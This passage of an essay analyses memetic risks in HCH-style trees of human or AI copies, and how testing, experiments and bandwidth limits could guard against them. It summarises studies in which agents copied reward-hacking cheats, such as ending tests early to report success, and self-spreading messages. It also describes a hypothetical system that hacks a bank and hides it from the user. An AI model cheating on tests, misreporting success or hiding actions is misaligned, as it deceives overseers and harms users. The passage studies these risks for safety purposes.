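Above the threshold, growth stops once most nodes already receive the message. For p = 0.5, ignoring m, the final level r satisfies r = 1 − (1 − r/2)³. Substituting x = 1 − r/2 gives 2(1 − x) = 1 − x³. Dividing by 1 − x gives x² + x = 1, so x is about 0.618 and r is about 0.764.

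A tree's size alone therefore isn't enough for a message to reach the top. In both trees of depth 40, about 12 trillion bottom nodes write one. With p = 0.5, each message has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting past all forty readers, so some probably will. With p = 0.3, the chance is about one in 800 quintillion. Wentworth's exponentially large tree is dangerous only if the messages also multiply faster than readers drop them.

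A tester would need about four million runs of each tree to tell the two apart reliably from their outcomes at depth 3. With planted messages, about 90 trials for each tree would be enough.

The tester should plant both true and false messages. If nodes pass on true warnings 50% of the time and false ones 30%, a deep tree will amplify the true warnings and lose nearly all the false ones, which is what Hugh would want.

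### Rarer messages that persuade better

Like planted mistakes, planted messages have to resemble the tree's own. Suppose there is also a second message that only one node in a billion would write, but that readers pass on 90% of the time. Taken separately, the two messages reach the top this often:

| Depth | One in a million, p = 0.5 | One in a billion, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.1 in a million | 0.03 in a million |
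| 10 | 171 in a million | 33 in a million |
| 20 | 1.0% | 48% |
| 30 | 36% | 99.9% |

At depth 3, the second message would turn up about once in 33 million trees, and a tester would probably never think of it, but by depth 20 it is the main problem. Rarity offers little protection, because making the first message a thousand times rarer would delay its rise by only 17 layers.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to breed such messages for AI agents. They gave one agent a message and instructions to spread it, then had it talk to a fresh agent. The system wiped their conversation afterward, so the message could survive only in files the second agent kept. A language model rewrote the messages over many generations, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best over two steps.

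Messages that told agents to take some action spread at roughly constant rates after a small early drop, so a two-step test predicted their behavior in longer chains fairly well. The test was less reliable for messages that promoted an ideology. Some of these kept spreading but lost their original point, as when a message about American dominance turned into one about the agents' own computer systems. A tester who counted only how often messages were passed on would have missed this change.

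Papadopoulos and colleagues give the same threshold as the tree model. If each contact passes the message on with probability p, the message tends to spread when agents meet more than 1/p others. The same methods failed to produce successful messages in a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message. The researchers also found no evidence of very successful spread on a real social network for agents, and judged the present risk to be limited.

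Their selection was artificial, but in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) saw messages become more persuasive without deliberate selection. They trained small models that learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by ending the test early to report success. Other models then used the cheaters' code as a reference for their own tasks and passed the code they wrote to the next model. On hard tasks, cheating in one chain became more common from step to step, even though the original cheater was gone. Comments justifying the cheat also became more frequent and more persuasive.

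The researchers tested how far the later version would spread by showing it to other models and letting them revise their work after a failed test. When its first attempt failed, Qwen3-235B went on to cheat 83% of the time after seeing code from the sixth step, compared with 16% after seeing the original cheater's code. An experiment that planted only the original code would have badly underestimated the danger. Some of the difference may be because a stronger model wrote the later code.

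Hu and colleagues also derived a threshold. Suppose each agent reads k earlier solutions, all of which passed the test. Let θ be the chance that it cheats successfully when exactly one of them is a cheat, and u its chance of passing when none is. While cheats are rare, each step multiplies their share of the passing solutions by about

R = kθ/u.

With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, R is 0.56 if agents pass 90% of the time without cheating, but 1.67 if they pass only 30% of the time. Easy tasks produce enough honest solutions to keep cheats from spreading, but hard tasks produce too few. Tests on easy questions can therefore miss cheating that would spread when the tree is used on hard ones.

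One of their experiments closely resembles a single node of a tree. A model received four solutions to a task, one from a cheater and three from honest models, and wrote the final version. The final version was almost never a cheat if an honest solution had also passed the test, but with some models, cheating often survived if none had. A parent in HCH may similarly be safe from a bad subanswer as long as another copy has found a good one.

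### Cheating among teammates

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the largest study of this kind of spread, with 17 experiments on six leading models and 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed the designs and predictions in advance. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test passed only with a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and required agents to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified.

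When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' earlier work. Once the record contained a cheat labeled as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw that cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Testing single agents, which amounts to testing a tree of depth 0, would not have revealed this effect, but a test with one planted cheat did so immediately.

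In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then read the record still cheated. This suggests that an HCH node may help spread a false claim even when it reports its doubts alongside the claim. Leaving the claim out might be safer, though Vaid didn't test that.

To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Over several rounds, each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 others always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, and the rest cheated 2% of the time.

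These networks differ from a tree of subquestions in ways that probably made spreading easier. All the agents in a network worked on the same problem, so an agent could copy a neighbor's cheat as its own solution, and only a cheat could pass. In a tree, a warning about a hidden fault doesn't help the copy above add up Hugh's repair bills. Neighbors also saw each other's work repeatedly, so an agent that had resisted a cheat could see it again, whereas in weak HCH an answer goes up once and never returns. The 44% isn't a transmission rate, because an agent could have several cheating neighbors. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

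In another experiment, closer to HCH, agents who had seen an accepted cheat got a new problem and an empty record. If they could still see the earlier conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Isolating the context seems to have stopped most of the carryover, at least when nobody was trying to put the cheat into the notes.

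Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. If these were transmission rates in a tree with three subquestions per node, the first would be well above the threshold for spreading and the second well below it. Testers should therefore plant messages that the copies wrote.

The model mattered just as much. About 80% of the agents were copies of one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied some cheats more readily than nearly any other model they tried. Transmission rates, like attractors, may not carry over from one person's tree to another's.

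### Copies that run experiments or stay on guard

Collman suggested to Wentworth that HCH is especially vulnerable to memetic selection because its nodes rarely check anything against the world. He asked whether things would still go badly wrong if the nodes were people in a laboratory who could run experiments on a significant share of the subquestions.

In the model, checks that catch a share c of false messages reduce the transmission rate from p to p(1 − c). With three subquestions and p = 0.5, catching just over a third of false messages brings the tree below the threshold. With p = 0.9, it takes about 63%. A copy of Hugh could phone a garage about the hidden fault, which would stop most false alarms. But if the message is that Hugh ought to care about something else, no phone call could check it. The messages that survive would increasingly be ones that no experiment can test. Experiments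 should therefore do more to prevent factual errors in a tree than to keep it faithful to Hugh.

Wentworth agreed that experiments would make him much more optimistic, but he didn't think their absence was fatal, because people already know a great deal about the world and copies of him would work hard to stay in touch with it. When he pictured these copies in an HCH tree, they mostly refused to take part. He thought they would do fine in something more like a society, with small teams, forums and rewards for solving problems. He didn't expect memetic selection to cripple them, because they would be watching for it, though he wasn't confident of this.

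Experiments with AI agents give some support to staying on guard. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune to them, even when the researchers tried to breed messages that would get around the warning. Some of the warned agents talked the other agent out of its message. In one of Vaid's experiments, a warning from an honest teammate reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. The warning did much less once the record had labeled the cheat as accepted, and 82% still cheated. A node in HCH might be in a similar position if the copy below it has already endorsed a claim.

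Guarding against bad messages can also block good ones. The reviewers that Hu and colleagues used to block cheats rejected some genuine solutions, and a copy of Hugh who distrusts every urgent message might throw away a true warning about his brakes. The warned agents also had an easier task than Hugh's copies would have, because the messages they saw contained an open request to pass something on. A one-sided argument that seems to answer the question gives a reader much less reason for suspicion.

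Wentworth was far more pessimistic about trees made of most other people. He thought memetic selection already does serious damage to our civilization. He also distrusted his own optimism, since most people probably imagine that a society of their copies would avoid the usual failures, and most of them are probably wrong.

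## Limiting what each copy can read, so that tests can cover every case

Christiano proposed letting each copy read so little at a time that a dangerously persuasive message wouldn't fit, so that copies wouldn't have to recognize such messages to be protected from them. The limit would also help with testing. If a person can receive only a limited number of different messages, testers can try all of them, and then a copy of that person won't see anything new, however deep the tree is.

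### Harder to mislead than one person

Christiano points out in *Universality and security amplification* that voting can't help when one argument would persuade every copy to sabotage the work. He calls such a message an attack. Security amplification means combining copies into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

Christiano gave the toy example of a person who goes wrong on reading the phrase "not playing solitaire". If each copy reads only one word of the input, no copy sees the phrase. Arguments are harder to handle this way because somebody has to judge them, but separate copies can each check whether one step follows without reading the rest. He acknowledged that a bad argument might still look convincing at every level of detail, though he struggled to think of a plausible example.

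His general argument gives each question Q a complexity,

k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q),

where μ(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning person who makes up questions at random comes up with Q. A question that turns up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and k⁰ the complexity at which questions become too simple to split. If k⁰ is below kᴬ, the tree can split any question that might contain an attack into pieces too simple to contain one. The simplest attack on the group is then more complex than the simplest attack on the person, and a group made of such groups should be harder still to attack.

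This works only if subquestions are simpler than the questions they come from. Half the time, Christiano's random process makes up a question and then picks one of its N subquestions. A subquestion Q′ therefore has a probability of at least Σμ(Qᵢ)/(2N), where the Qᵢ are all the questions that lead to it. So Q′ is more probable, and therefore simpler, than Hugh's question if Hugh's question makes up less than 1/(2N) of that sum, which is one sixth for three subquestions. "What does a gearbox repair cost?" easily meets this condition, since it also comes up for people buying a van or arguing with a garage.

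This protection requires withholding useful information, because the condition counts a subquestion as simpler only if its reader couldn't easily guess the question behind it. With 16 subquestions per node, each one has to leave out about five bits of information about the original question, and the icy road is the sort of detail that would be left out. Christiano was sure that his definition of complexity wasn't the right one, but a better one would probably involve a similar tradeoff between protection and information.

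### From ten bits to a page

Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, converted these numbers into message lengths. A set of 10⁸ messages can cover every sequence of two words from a vocabulary of 10,000, or messages of about ten words in typical English, where each word is partly predictable from the others. A set of 10³⁰ can cover about seven arbitrary words or 38 words of typical English.

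Saunders calls a person who may read only messages from such a set a low-bandwidth overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer, like each of Hugh's copies, reads as much as they can in fifteen minutes to a day. Ought's film-review judges were also high-bandwidth, because the 400 characters they could see at depth 1 come to about 70 words. Saunders warned against mixing up the evidence for the two kinds of overseer. If people who can read a page fail to divide a task, people who can read only two words will fail too, but success with pages doesn't show that two words would be enough.

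Christiano estimated that one person could try a message every 30 seconds, or about 200,000 a year.

| Size of message | Possible messages | Time for one person to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | about 8½ hours |
| 27 bits | 134 million | about 670 working years |
| 100 bits | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 6 trillion trillion working years |
| A page of 500 typical words | about 10⁴⁰⁰ | never |

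A few hundred people could test every message in the second row (27 bits) in two or three years. For the third row (100 bits), even a computer that tried a billion messages a second would need 40 trillion years. Exhaustive testing therefore becomes impractical somewhere between 27 and 100 bits.

The limit also has to cover everything a node reads, including its subanswers. A node with three subquestions reads its own question and three subanswers. If each of these four messages could take 100 different values, there would be 100⁴, or 10⁸, combinations.

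Beyond the limit, testers have to sample. If 100 million random messages contain no attack, the true rate could still be 3 in 100 million, which would allow more than 500 billion attacks in a tree of depth 40. Christiano suspected that people who deliberately look for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling does. If so, finding no attacks in a deliberate search is more reassuring than finding none in a random sample, but nearly all the messages remain untried. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano later founded, tries never to assume that a system behaves similarly on tested and untested inputs.

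### A tree of depth 40 that people could run

If messages were very short, testers would not have to extrapolate. Suppose every question and every answer in weak HCH is one of 1,024 possible messages, and Hugh always responds to the same input in the same way. Testers first record his unaided answer to each question, which gives them level 0. He then works through all the questions again, and whenever he asks a subquestion, the testers look up the answer in the level-0 list. His new answers form level 1, which the testers use to build level 2, and so on.

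Reaching level 40 takes 41 × 1,024 = 41,984 sessions, or about five working years at fifteen minutes each. The sessions produce the exact answer that a tree with 18 quintillion nodes would give to each question it can receive.

A tree that can receive only 1,024 questions isn't much use. Bigger problems need pointers, which let a copy refer to material without seeing it. In an example from Ought, one copy wants to multiply 300 by 5,019, but the next copy sees only "What is #1 * #2?" It can ask another copy whether #1 equals 1, or open #2, without ever seeing both numbers at once. Christiano calls this meta-execution. Each copy still sees one of a limited set of messages, so testers can still check every response. But the material behind the pointers can be of any size, so the level-by-level lists no longer cover everything the tree might do.

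Saunders pointed out that once testers have recorded every response, a lookup table can replace the person. This eliminates random lapses and the unfamiliar pages that limited the guarantee for the arithmetic learner. Saunders also used the table to check people's intuitions, since anyone who doubts that a tree of lookup tables could do some task should equally doubt that a tree of restricted people could.

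### Translating a sentence that nobody reads

"Mon avocat est trop mûr" is French for "My avocado is too ripe", but *avocat* can also mean lawyer and *mûr* can mean mature. Suppose no copy may see more than two words at a time, apart from a fixed instruction. The tree could proceed as follows:

1. The top node gets a pointer to the sentence and asks which neighboring words belong together. One copy sees "mon avocat" and answers yes. Another sees "avocat est" and answers no.
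2. A copy that reads "mon avocat" returns pointers to two meanings, "my lawyer" and "my avocado". Another reads "trop mûr" and returns "too ripe" and "too mature".
3. Further copies each compare one noun with one adjective. "Avocado" goes well with "ripe" and "lawyer" doesn't. A lawyer could be mature, but people rarely complain about it.
4. A last copy puts the pointers to the winning meanings in English word order, without opening them.

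Christiano sketched much the same method, in which copies list the possible meanings of each part and judge how plausible the combinations are. It works here because people can explain why "ripe" describes avocados rather than lawyers.

"Il m'a posé un lapin" is more difficult. It literally means "he put down a rabbit for me", but it is an idiom for "he stood me up". Copies that see "a posé" and "un lapin" separately will translate both correctly, and the tree will return a sentence about a rabbit. Showing someone each verb with its object would catch this error, since a French speaker can recognize the idiom from *posé* and *lapin* alone, but the designers have to think of this check first.

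Other knowledge may be impossible to check. A fluent speaker can often tell that a sentence is wrong, but only after hearing all of it, and without being able to say why. Christiano accepted that the tree would lose such abilities. It might know no French and be able to suggest only consulting a dictionary. He called the person at each node an "impoverished overseer", who can respond to only the billion most common questions.

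Christiano was more hopeful about pictures, after three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about an image that the judge can't see. One debater says it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then defends that claim by describing lines and angles, until the dispute comes down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. He thought the honest debater could win quite easily. Wei Dai replied with photos of two people who look alike. Most of us can tell such people apart but can't describe the difference, so an honest debater couldn't point to the features that distinguish them.

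### What a restricted copy no longer understands

Wei Dai's main objection was that people may know how to help someone the way they know French, mostly through habits that they can use only when they see a whole request in its context. A copy that sees only fragments would lose those habits and take everything literally, often without noticing that a request was ambiguous. If a user asked a system built from such copies to make some money, it might hack into a bank because it didn't realize that the user would object.

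Christiano answered that this would be a failure of competence, which he expected a competent system to avoid. The restricted copies must not work against the user, for example by hiding the hack so that the user can't object to it. A better understanding of people can come later, as the tree grows and learns from books and human experts. Dai conceded that he had misread what Christiano meant by corrigibility, and Christiano called the objection reasonable but not decisive.

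Dai had already seen a problem with learning from outside. If the tree takes in human knowledge in large pieces, it risks taking in an attack too, but small pieces leave out what it needs to learn. This seems to me a bigger problem for faithfulness than for French, since a dictionary can supply a missing word but no reference book lists what Hugh would mind. Christiano also recognized the danger. In *Prize for probable problems*, a 2018 contest for objections to his approach, he wrote that the approach might fail because some parts of thinking may be both too big to learn safely from a person and impossible to split safely.

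The 2026 experiment, in which agents left each other 300-character notes, gives a rough idea of how much ability is lost when copies can read less. The notes failed to pass on a good part of what earlier agents had gained, even though 300 characters is about 50 words, more than Christiano would consider safe. The experiment measured learning, so it doesn't show whether short notes also made the agents harder to mislead.

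Christiano's hope that a tree could make up for such losses rests on universality, the idea that enough reasoners above some threshold can eventually work out almost anything. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. If someone with an IQ of 180 could prove it in 2,000 years, starting from arithmetic, and each 20-point drop in IQ made the work take 100 times as long, someone with an IQ of 120 would need 2,000 × 100³ years, or two billion. These figures are guesses, and they describe a person who can think about a whole problem. The restricted tree instead depends on whether responses to a billion simple questions form a sufficient core for everything else, which Christiano didn't claim to know. He thought that if amplification works, researchers are about as likely to understand such a core explicitly as to end up with a messy one learned from people.

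Saunders became more nervous about the approach. In his view, a low-bandwidth tree doesn't really learn to reason from humans, because humans first have to work out explicitly how to reason. He later described a team of safety researchers who write out responses to 100 million questions in advance. The team's foresight would limit how faithful such a tree could be, since no kind and sensible person would be at the nodes to notice when a rule gave a strange result.

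### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Even a perfect table might not be enough. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the tree to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, where a person who speaks only English follows written rules that let the room hold a conversation in Chinese. The person inside can't make the room order the dinner they like. In the same way, good people who each carry out one step of a program can't make the program good if they don't understand what it is doing. When Yudkowsky asked what a large tree would look like, Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, and none of them understands the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", a term that Christiano seemed to find amusing and perhaps fair.

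Christiano agreed that safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole, but replied that harmful aims come from particular kinds of optimization (searching for whatever scores best by some standard). He hoped to combine the copies without using those kinds, and he thought experiments on simple tasks could settle whether difficult work can be divided that way.

One of Christiano's examples shows how easily the wrong kind of optimization can get in. A copy asks what the user wants, and then asks which behavior is best according to those values. In Hugh's case, the first answer might be that he wants to spend as little as possible over five years, and the second that he should cancel his insurance. Both questions are short and look harmless, so a tester who tried every message separately would approve them. The harm comes from treating a rough summary as everything Hugh cares about. Christiano preferred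 to ask what to do given that the summary is only a best guess about Hugh's wishes, which leaves room to check with Hugh. But someone has to know that the wording matters, and Christiano said that "just being sensible" wouldn't be enough. He expected it to go well only if researchers came to understand which kinds of optimization cause trouble.

A commenter argued more generally that a tree flexible enough to be useful can probably run any program, so an attacker could hide a harmful program in the input and the copies would carry it out one symbol at a time. Saunders added that the narrow messages would make such a program harder for the tree to notice. Narrow messages might therefore make the tree as a whole less safe, even though they would make each node safer. Christiano later decided that meta-execution couldn't provide security amplification by itself, although he still found the basic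 approach plausible.

Testers could look for harmful combinations by running shallow trees and reading the complete record, which no copy in the tree can do. That would probably catch the canceled insurance. But testers would again be able to check only a sample, because 100 million messages form 10¹⁶ pairs and 10²⁴ sequences of three.
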